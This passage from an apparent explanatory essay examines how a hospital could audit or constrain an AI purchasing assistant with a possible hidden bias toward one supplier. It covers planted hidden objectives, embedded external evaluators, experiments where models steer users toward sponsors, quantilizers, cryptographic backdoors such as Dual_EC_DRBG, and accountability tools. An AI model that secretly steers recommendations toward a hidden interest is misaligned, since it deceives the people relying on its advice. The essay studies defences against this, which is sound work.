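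The investigator also lacked the training data, which would have made its task almost trivial. For the models trained on conversations, half of the 6,000 conversations used to plant the behaviour demonstrated it. An auditor who read ten at random would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing no demonstration. A real assistant's bias towards large suppliers would appear in a much smaller share of a much larger dataset, but searching that data for comparisons between suppliers could still be more productive than studying the activations.

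The tools also work better together than this competition suggests. An audit with inside access that ends in ten guesses has not shown that any of them is true, but it gives the officer ten factors to vary in paired tests, which can show whether each one changes the choice.

### Who can look inside

The hospital can require access to prompts, payments and logs in its contract with the vendor. Training records and activations are much harder to get, since for most commercial models only the developer has them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release.

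In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the companies build and use their models. The arrangement was voluntary, and the companies kept considerable control over what evaluators could see and publish.

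Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The stated aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. This resembles Christiano's problem, with the company in place of the agent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of the access.

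In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the agreement, and Transluce describes its part in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Some of the limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Reuters |
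| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relevant code and data, training runs with available reasoning and rewards, and checkpoints | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and only staff whom OpenAI authorises | UA.News |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |
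| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Transluce |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. The terms support his criticism, since Apollo's six researchers have four months and an agreed list of questions, while METR's six at Anthropic have access much closer to that of ordinary staff.

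The companies also limit what the evaluators can publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers of these reports will sometimes have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, much as the officer does with the assistant.

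None of these evaluators is likely to examine the hospital's purchasing assistant. METR may not see Anthropic's customer data, which probably includes the prompts that other firms write for their own products. The evaluators at OpenAI mostly look for deception, sabotage and attempts to evade safeguards, rather than a mild preference for large medical suppliers. The hospital can obtain the assistant's instructions but not the training records that the evaluators can see, so probably neither has access to both. If a paired test finds a leaning that the prompt doesn't explain, the hospital's best course is to take the result to the vendor and ask the developer to trace the cause.

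A hospital that wanted to inspect an assistant on its own could choose one built on an openly available model and run it on its own computers. It could then read every prompt and activation without anyone's permission. Sheshadri and colleagues worked this way with Llama 3.3, using sparse autoencoders that Goodfire had released publicly. The hospital would need specialists to interpret the findings, and it would usually still lack the training data.

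## Limiting what the choice can be used for

If the hospital can't find out why its assistant prefers certain bids, it can still limit the preference's effect. It can ask the assistant to set out the alternatives, draw lots among the acceptable bids, fix the selection rule before the bids arrive, or forbid payments that would give someone a reason to tilt the choice. None of these measures requires access to the model's internals. But some of them discard part of the assistant's assessment of the bids, which is a loss if that assessment was good.

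### Asking for a comparison

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight-booking experiment in which Wu and colleagues had asked models to favour three sponsoring airlines. It tested ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each model again chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The new part was a set of short requests that a customer could add to the question. The researchers ran each request 100 times on each model and counted how often the model still recommended the sponsored flight.

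| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, and it lowered GPT-4o's rate more than a change on the website's side did. Telling GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer cut the rate from 45% to 26%, while the table request cut it to zero. The starting figure of 46.9% is uncertain because it depends on which AI judge classified the replies. Two other AI judges put it at 65% and 71% for the same replies, but all three put the rate after the table request below 2%.

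Maier and colleagues suggest that when options are presented in a neutral table, price dominates the choice and an instruction to favour someone has little influence. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the request for a table also included a rule to pick the cheapest flight. In the open models, that rule produced nearly the whole effect without a table. The table may have mattered more for GPT-4o, which still recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials under the price rule alone. Nobody tested a table without a rule for choosing from it, which is the case most relevant to the hospital. If the hospital had already decided to buy the cheapest acceptable pump, a hidden motive could have almost no effect on the choice.

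The experiment also favored the table because the researchers put both flights and their prices into the prompt, which gave the model a complete list to copy. A purchasing assistant that finds the bids itself can leave one out. It can also choose the columns. If the bids differ in ten features and the table has room for four, there are 210 possible tables, all accurate, and the fifth bid may look best in many of them. A column for comments would be even worse, since the chatbots in the book experiments steered readers partly by attaching caveats to the books they weren't promoting.

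The hospital should therefore not let the assistant build the table. The officer can choose the columns before she sees any bids, suppliers can fill in a form with the same fields, and ordinary software can line up their answers. She can then compare the assistant's recommendation with a table it didn't write. This adds some clerical work, but the hospital still benefits from the assistant's judgment because the officer may follow advice that the table doesn't support. Her freedom to do so also limits the protection. When the bids look about equal in the table, she will probably take the one the assistant recommends.

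A comparison also only helps people who think to ask for one. Maier and colleagues also repeated the payday-loan test, and the two OpenAI models suggested a lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. They argue that such a user is in no position to shop around. A nurse who runs out of dressings at night is in no position to do so either, so the hospital would do better to include the table in every recommendation.

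### Drawing lots

The officer could pick one of the eight acceptable bids at random. Over many tenders, the parts company would then earn only the average profit, whatever the assistant's motives. But the hospital would get only average pumps. With the earlier standard deviation of $1,000 in quality, it would lose the $1,420 per tender that a good assistant adds.

A compromise is to let the assistant rank the bids and then pick one at random from the top of its ranking. AI safety researchers call the general version a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). Her example is an AI system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the system searches for the very best way to make money, it may find one that nobody would have wanted, which is less likely if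 it picks at random among fairly good ways.

A quantilizer needs three ingredients: a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted way of choosing, a score for each option, and a fraction q. It works as follows:

1. Rank the options by score.
2. Go down the ranking until the options passed have a total probability of q under P.
3. Draw one of them, giving each option x the probability Q(x) = P(x)/q.

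If several options tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to P.

The attraction is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the ranking. No option ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under P. So if h(x) is the harm that option x would do, and is never negative,

average harm under Q = Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x) h(x)

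With eight equally likely bids and q = ½, the assistant picks four, and one of those is drawn at random, so each has a one-in-four chance. If a plain lottery among all eight would cost the hospital an average of $500 in hidden harm, a draw from the four can cost it at most $1,000 on average, even if the assistant picked them to do as much harm as possible. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

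The guarantee limits the harm to the hospital, but the assistant can still do a good deal for its hidden aim. If it fills the hat with the four bids out of eight that earn the parts company the most, those bids' earnings will on average lie 1.42, 0.85, 0.47 and 0.15 standard deviations above the mean. A random draw from the four then averages 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, about half of the 1.42 the assistant would get by choosing freely.

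| Bids the assistant may put in the hat | Gain per tender to a hidden aim |
|---|---|
| 1 (free choice) | $1,420 |
| 2 | $1,140 |
| 4 | $730 |
| 6 | $380 |
| 8 (plain lottery) | $0 |

An honest assistant would put the four best pumps in the hat, and by the same arithmetic it would add $730 in quality instead of the $1,420 it would add without the lottery. Drawing lots cuts the honest benefit and the hidden gain in the same proportion, because the draw works the same way whether the pumps were ranked by quality or by the hidden aim. The lottery gets the hospital better pumps from a biased assistant only if the hidden aim conflicts with quality. If the two are unrelated, the hospital gets average pumps from that assistant with or without the lottery.

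Drawing lots makes more sense when one acceptable option could do serious damage. The assistant that favored a particular network-connected pump had an 87% chance of getting it selected at least once in 40 tenders. If the officer drew one of the assistant's four bids at random each time, the chance would fall to about 40%, and if the draw included all eight bids, it would fall to 22%. That is a large improvement, but even 22% is uncomfortably high if the pump is really dangerous.

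*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, which is the hardest part for the hospital. A lottery among the acceptable bids is only as impartial as the list of bids. If the fifth supplier enters two more bids through subsidiaries, it has three of the ten bids, and its chance of winning rises from 12.5% to 30%. An assistant that invites the bidders could favor the parts company in the same way, by inviting more suppliers that use its parts.

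*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile for AI agents in general, because it restricts everything the agent plans and does. The paper describes a different limit, which is to train a system without ever rewarding it for outcomes beyond a set time. Such training should give a purchasing assistant less reason to accept a worse deal now for an advantage next year, but it would not address a simple preference for one supplier.

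### Constants that nobody could explain

A rule fixed in advance would keep more of the quality than a lottery does. If the hospital writes a formula to rank the bids and buys the top-ranked one, the assistant has nothing left to choose. But someone still has to choose the formula. Cryptographers have worked on the same problem for decades, because a cipher often depends on constants that its designer must pick from a vast number of acceptable ones.

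In 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design that scrambles data with a set of fixed tables. De Meyer and Vaudenay explain in *DES S-box Generator* that the designers published the whole cipher but kept their reasons for choosing those tables secret until 1994. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a team at Bell Laboratories warned that the tables might contain hidden trapdoors. Another report found structures that seemed to strengthen the cipher and others that seemed to weaken it, but cautioned that people easily see patterns in random data. The National Security Agency then revealed several of the design criteria, but the suspicion continued.

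The secret reason turned out to be a good one. Coppersmith disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers had built in protection against differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by studying how small differences between messages affect the output. By then, other researchers had discovered and published the method. With that protection, an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of messages of his own choosing to break DES this way. If the critics had insisted on tables filled from the digits of π, they would have removed all grounds for suspicion but probably got a weaker cipher.

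A later American standard is the opposite warning. Dual_EC_DRBG generates the random numbers that encryption needs. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on a curve that a computer can add together or multiply by whole numbers. At each step the generator computes a secret number r, outputs most of the digits of rQ, and derives its next secret from rP. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. She can guess the few missing digits of rQ and multiply by e:

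e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

She now has the next secret and can predict all of the generator's later output. Everyone else can confirm that the generator runs correctly with these points, but they can't tell whether someone knows e, because working it out from P and Q would take far too long. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) lists work on the generator under the title "Dual EC: a standardized back door".

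### How many natural rules are there?

Designers responded to such worries with "nothing-up-my-sleeve" numbers, taken from sources too ordinary for anyone to have tampered with. MD5, a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking number, takes its constants from sin(1), sin(2) and so on up to sin(64). Other designs use square roots or the digits of e. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) try to measure how much freedom this leaves a dishonest designer. They write from the attacker's point of view as a warning, and don't claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard this way.

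Their example is the elliptic curve, an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b that two people can use to agree on a secret key. A central authority publishes a and b, and the public accepts any curve that resists all the known attacks. Suppose the authority knows an attack that nobody else has discovered, and that it works on a small fraction of the curves the public would accept. The authority only has to publish one of those curves. It is in the same position as the purchasing assistant, with the public as the overseer and far more than eight options.

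Some standards use a hash function to derive the curve from a "seed". In practice nobody can run such a function backwards, but the designer can try one seed after another until one gives a curve with the property they want. This undercuts a company's claim, quoted by SafeCurves, a website that assesses curves, that with this method "no trapdoors can have been placed in the parameters". As a harmless stand-in for a secret weakness, Bernstein and colleagues looked for a curve whose coefficient b began with BADA55EC, which happens about once in 4.3 billion tries. For one standard size of curve, 41 graphics cards found a suitable seed within seven hours.

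Taking the seed from e or π doesn't fully prevent this, because the designer can't change the constant but can still try different procedures for using it. Bernstein and colleagues listed the details that such a procedure must specify and counted the settings that wouldn't arouse suspicion.

| Detail | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| Which familiar constant, or its reciprocal | About 34 |
| How to read digits from it | About 3 |
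| Which hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter | 9 |
| Length of the input and order of its bytes | 12 |
| How to get the second coefficient's seed from the first | 8 |

These multiply to roughly 900,000 procedures, and the researchers give the total as about 2²⁰, or a million. They wanted a curve with BADA55 somewhere in the coefficient a. Any one procedure had about a 1 in 136,000 chance of producing such a curve, and several did. The researchers presented one based on cos(1), with the innocent-sounding explanation that other designers had already used sin(1), e and π. In their experience, people who see a single procedure find it very hard to imagine how many others there could have been.

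*Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) gives the formula that connects this freedom to the danger. If a fraction ε of the acceptable curves is secretly weak, and the designer can choose among N of them, the chance that at least one is weak is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

Someone who can choose among a million procedures has about a 65% chance of reaching a weakness that affects one curve in a million. Stricter rules leave fewer options. If the public insists on the smallest coefficients that work, Bernstein and colleagues still count 294,912 defensible ways to define "smallest". If it accepts only the fastest secure curve, they estimate that fewer than 960 options remain, and the chance of reaching a one-in-a-million weakness drops to 0.1%. They knew of no proposal that left exactly one curve.

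Whoever writes the hospital's formula has the same kind of freedom. They might count only the purchase price, or five or ten years of costs. There might be three reasonable ways to score repairs and four ways to weight the two scores, which makes 36 formulas. If each formula independently had a one-in-eight chance of putting the fifth supplier first, at least one would do so 99% of the time. Real formulas mostly agree, so the true figure is lower, but an assistant that drafts the formula after reading the bids would often find one that puts its preferred supplier first.

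The hospital can fix its formula before any supplier has bid, when nobody yet knows which formula favours whom. In cryptography, announcing a procedure early proves nothing, because a curve designer can compute the result of every procedure before choosing which to announce. An assistant that remembers past tenders could still guess that a heavy weight on repair time will favour the fifth supplier, so it is safer to have a person write the formula, or at least to have two people write one independently and ask them to explain the differences.

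Someone also has to check that the buyer used the rule. Brainpool, a German consortium that objected to unexplained seeds, published a procedure that started from the digits of e. Bernstein and colleagues ran it and found that it didn't generate most of Brainpool's own standard curves. The procedure that did generate them appeared in another document some years later. Bernstein and colleagues found no sign on Brainpool's website that anyone had noticed the discrepancy.

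### Proving that the hospital followed the rule

One drawback of publishing a formula early is that suppliers can tailor their bids to its weights. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, describe tools that let an organisation keep a rule secret and still prove that it didn't change the rule later. They call their goal procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules applied in every case.

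One of these tools is the cryptographic commitment. The hospital runs its formula through a program that produces a short code and an opening key, and publishes the code. The code reveals nothing about the formula. After the tender, the hospital releases the formula and the key, and anyone can check that they match the code. Finding a different formula that also matches would take an impossible amount of computing, so a match shows that the hospital settled on this formula before it published the code.

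Commitments can also prevent a lottery from being rigged. The officer and a representative of the suppliers each pick a whole number from 0 to 7 and publish a commitment to it. They open both, add the numbers and divide by eight, and the remainder decides which bid wins. If either of them picked at random, the draw is fair, because neither could see the other's number before committing. The hospital needs to penalize anyone who refuses to open a commitment after seeing an unwelcome result.

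The hospital might not want to reveal the formula even afterwards, or might have to keep the losing bidders' prices secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In a common illustration, a person wants to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the person says whether he swapped them. Someone who was bluffing would have to guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend can therefore be convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour. The hospital could use a mathematical version of this to prove that its sealed formula ranks the fifth bid first, while keeping both the formula and the other bids secret.

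*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies the same tools to an extreme case, in which a government proves that it followed secret rules for access to private data. Citizens would learn that the government had obeyed a rule but not whether the rule was tolerable. Kroll and colleagues point out that proving software matches its specification doesn't establish that the specification is lawful, sensible or fair. If the sealed formula gives ten points for a network connection because the assistant suggested it, the proof will confirm only that every bid was scored by that formula.

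The limit is tighter still if the hospital lets a language model choose and commits to the model instead of a formula. The vendor could then prove that this exact model, with these exact instructions, picked the fifth bid. But a preference left over from training would be part of the committed model, so the proof would show only that the model, including that preference, had run as usual. The commitment would still rule out an instruction that somebody slipped in for one tender. If the vendor has kept the model, the commitment would also let an auditor confirm, years later, that the copy she is running paired tests on is the one that made the purchase.

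Proofs about large models can also take a lot of computation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research that tries to reduce the computation required to prove how someone trained a model, and says the most compact kind of proof takes a prohibitive amount. A commitment takes almost none, so a hospital could reasonably start with one.

### Removing the interest

All of these measures leave the motive in place, whereas American law on medical kickbacks targets it directly. It is a federal crime to knowingly ask for or accept payment in return for recommending or ordering treatment that a federal health programme will pay for. Prosecutors don't have to show that any patient got the wrong drug, so they can use the law even when a doctor could defend each prescription on its own.

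A 2020 case applied such a limit to software. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, sold electronic health record systems that could show doctors alerts during consultations. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by arguing that doctors would prescribe more opioids and the client would earn back its money. According to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*, the system produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, so the payment came to less than half a cent per alert.

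A doctor who saw the alert was in the same position as the purchasing officer. She could check whether the patient was in pain and whether an opioid was a recognised treatment, and in many cases both would have been true, but neither check would have told her why the alert appeared. The payment was a single documented fact, whereas proving the harm prescription by prescription would have required investigators to reopen a huge number of consultations, many of them close calls.

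Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme and agreed to pay about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. The civil claims, which remain allegations, also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and false statements about what the software could do. The government said drug companies helped select the medical guidelines behind the alerts and the conditions that triggered them, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Better medical review would have caught some of this, but it would have had more trouble catching an alert that followed a respectable guideline the sponsor had picked from several. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) calls the case the Justice Department's first criminal action against an electronic health record company.

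The settlement still allowed sponsored alerts, but Practice Fusion had to hire an independent organisation to approve each one before use, and to publish documents about its misconduct. Outside approval is a weaker remedy than a ban, because a reviewer can reject a bad alert but can't easily tell whether a sound one would have existed without the sponsor.

The hospital can write the stronger version into its contract, requiring the vendor to accept no money from any company that might bid, or from those companies' own suppliers, and to let an auditor inspect its accounts. The vendor may charge more, since it loses whatever those companies would have paid. But the assistant can still use all its information about pumps.

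A ban on payments doesn't address motives that don't involve money. No one is known to have paid DeepSeek to favour Google's speech recognition, and inspecting the accounts wouldn't reveal that a model had learned from its raters to favour large suppliers. In such cases, the hospital can hide the suppliers' names, which the preference depends on. It would then have to supply each company's safety record separately so that the assistant could still take safety into account.

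### What the hospital loses if the assistant was right

Suppose the assistant is honest and its unexplained warning about the pump in humid wards is right. This knowledge goes unused part of the time under a lottery, and always under a fixed formula. For a comparison using the earlier numbers, take eight bids again, with no correlation between quality and the parts company's profit. Suppose also that someone without the hidden motive wrote the formula, and that its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the pumps' true quality.

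| How the hospital chooses | Quality added by an honest assistant or the formula | Gain to a hidden aim if the assistant is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant chooses freely | $1,420 | $1,420 |
| Draw from the assistant's top four | $730 | $730 |
| Draw from all eight | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed formula | $1,140 | $0 |
| Assistant chooses, vendor takes no payments | $1,420 | $0 if payments were the cause, otherwise $1,420 |

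The formula costs the hospital about $285 per tender compared with an honest assistant, and a biased assistant gains nothing under it. It does at least as well as the draw from four bids if its correlation with true quality is at least 0.51. Most buyers of medical equipment could probably write a formula that good, so lotteries are hard to recommend for ordinary purchases. They suit cases where nobody can say what makes one acceptable option better than another, or where choosing a bad one even once would be a disaster.

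Formulas do worse when most of the assistant's value comes from knowledge it doesn't explain. The DES designers, for example, knew about an attack that no outsider could have written into a rule. If the hospital's formula had a correlation of only 0.3 with quality, using it instead of an honest assistant would cost about $1,000 per tender, and the hospital might sensibly accept some risk of bias to avoid that loss. The hospital should adopt a comparison table and a ban on payments in any case, because they barely limit the assistant's judgment.

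The hospital could also let the assistant overrule the formula a limited number of times, such as in four of its 40 tenders a year, and require a written warning each time, like the one about humid wards. An honest assistant could use these exceptions when it had relevant information that the formula left out, but a biased one would use them where they most helped its hidden aim. The hospital should therefore allow no exceptions for purchases where a single bad choice would be dangerous. The parts company would still gain far less than the $57,000 a year it could expect from 40 free choices. The officer would have only four decisions to investigate closely, and she could check over the following years whether the pumps the assistant warned about failed.
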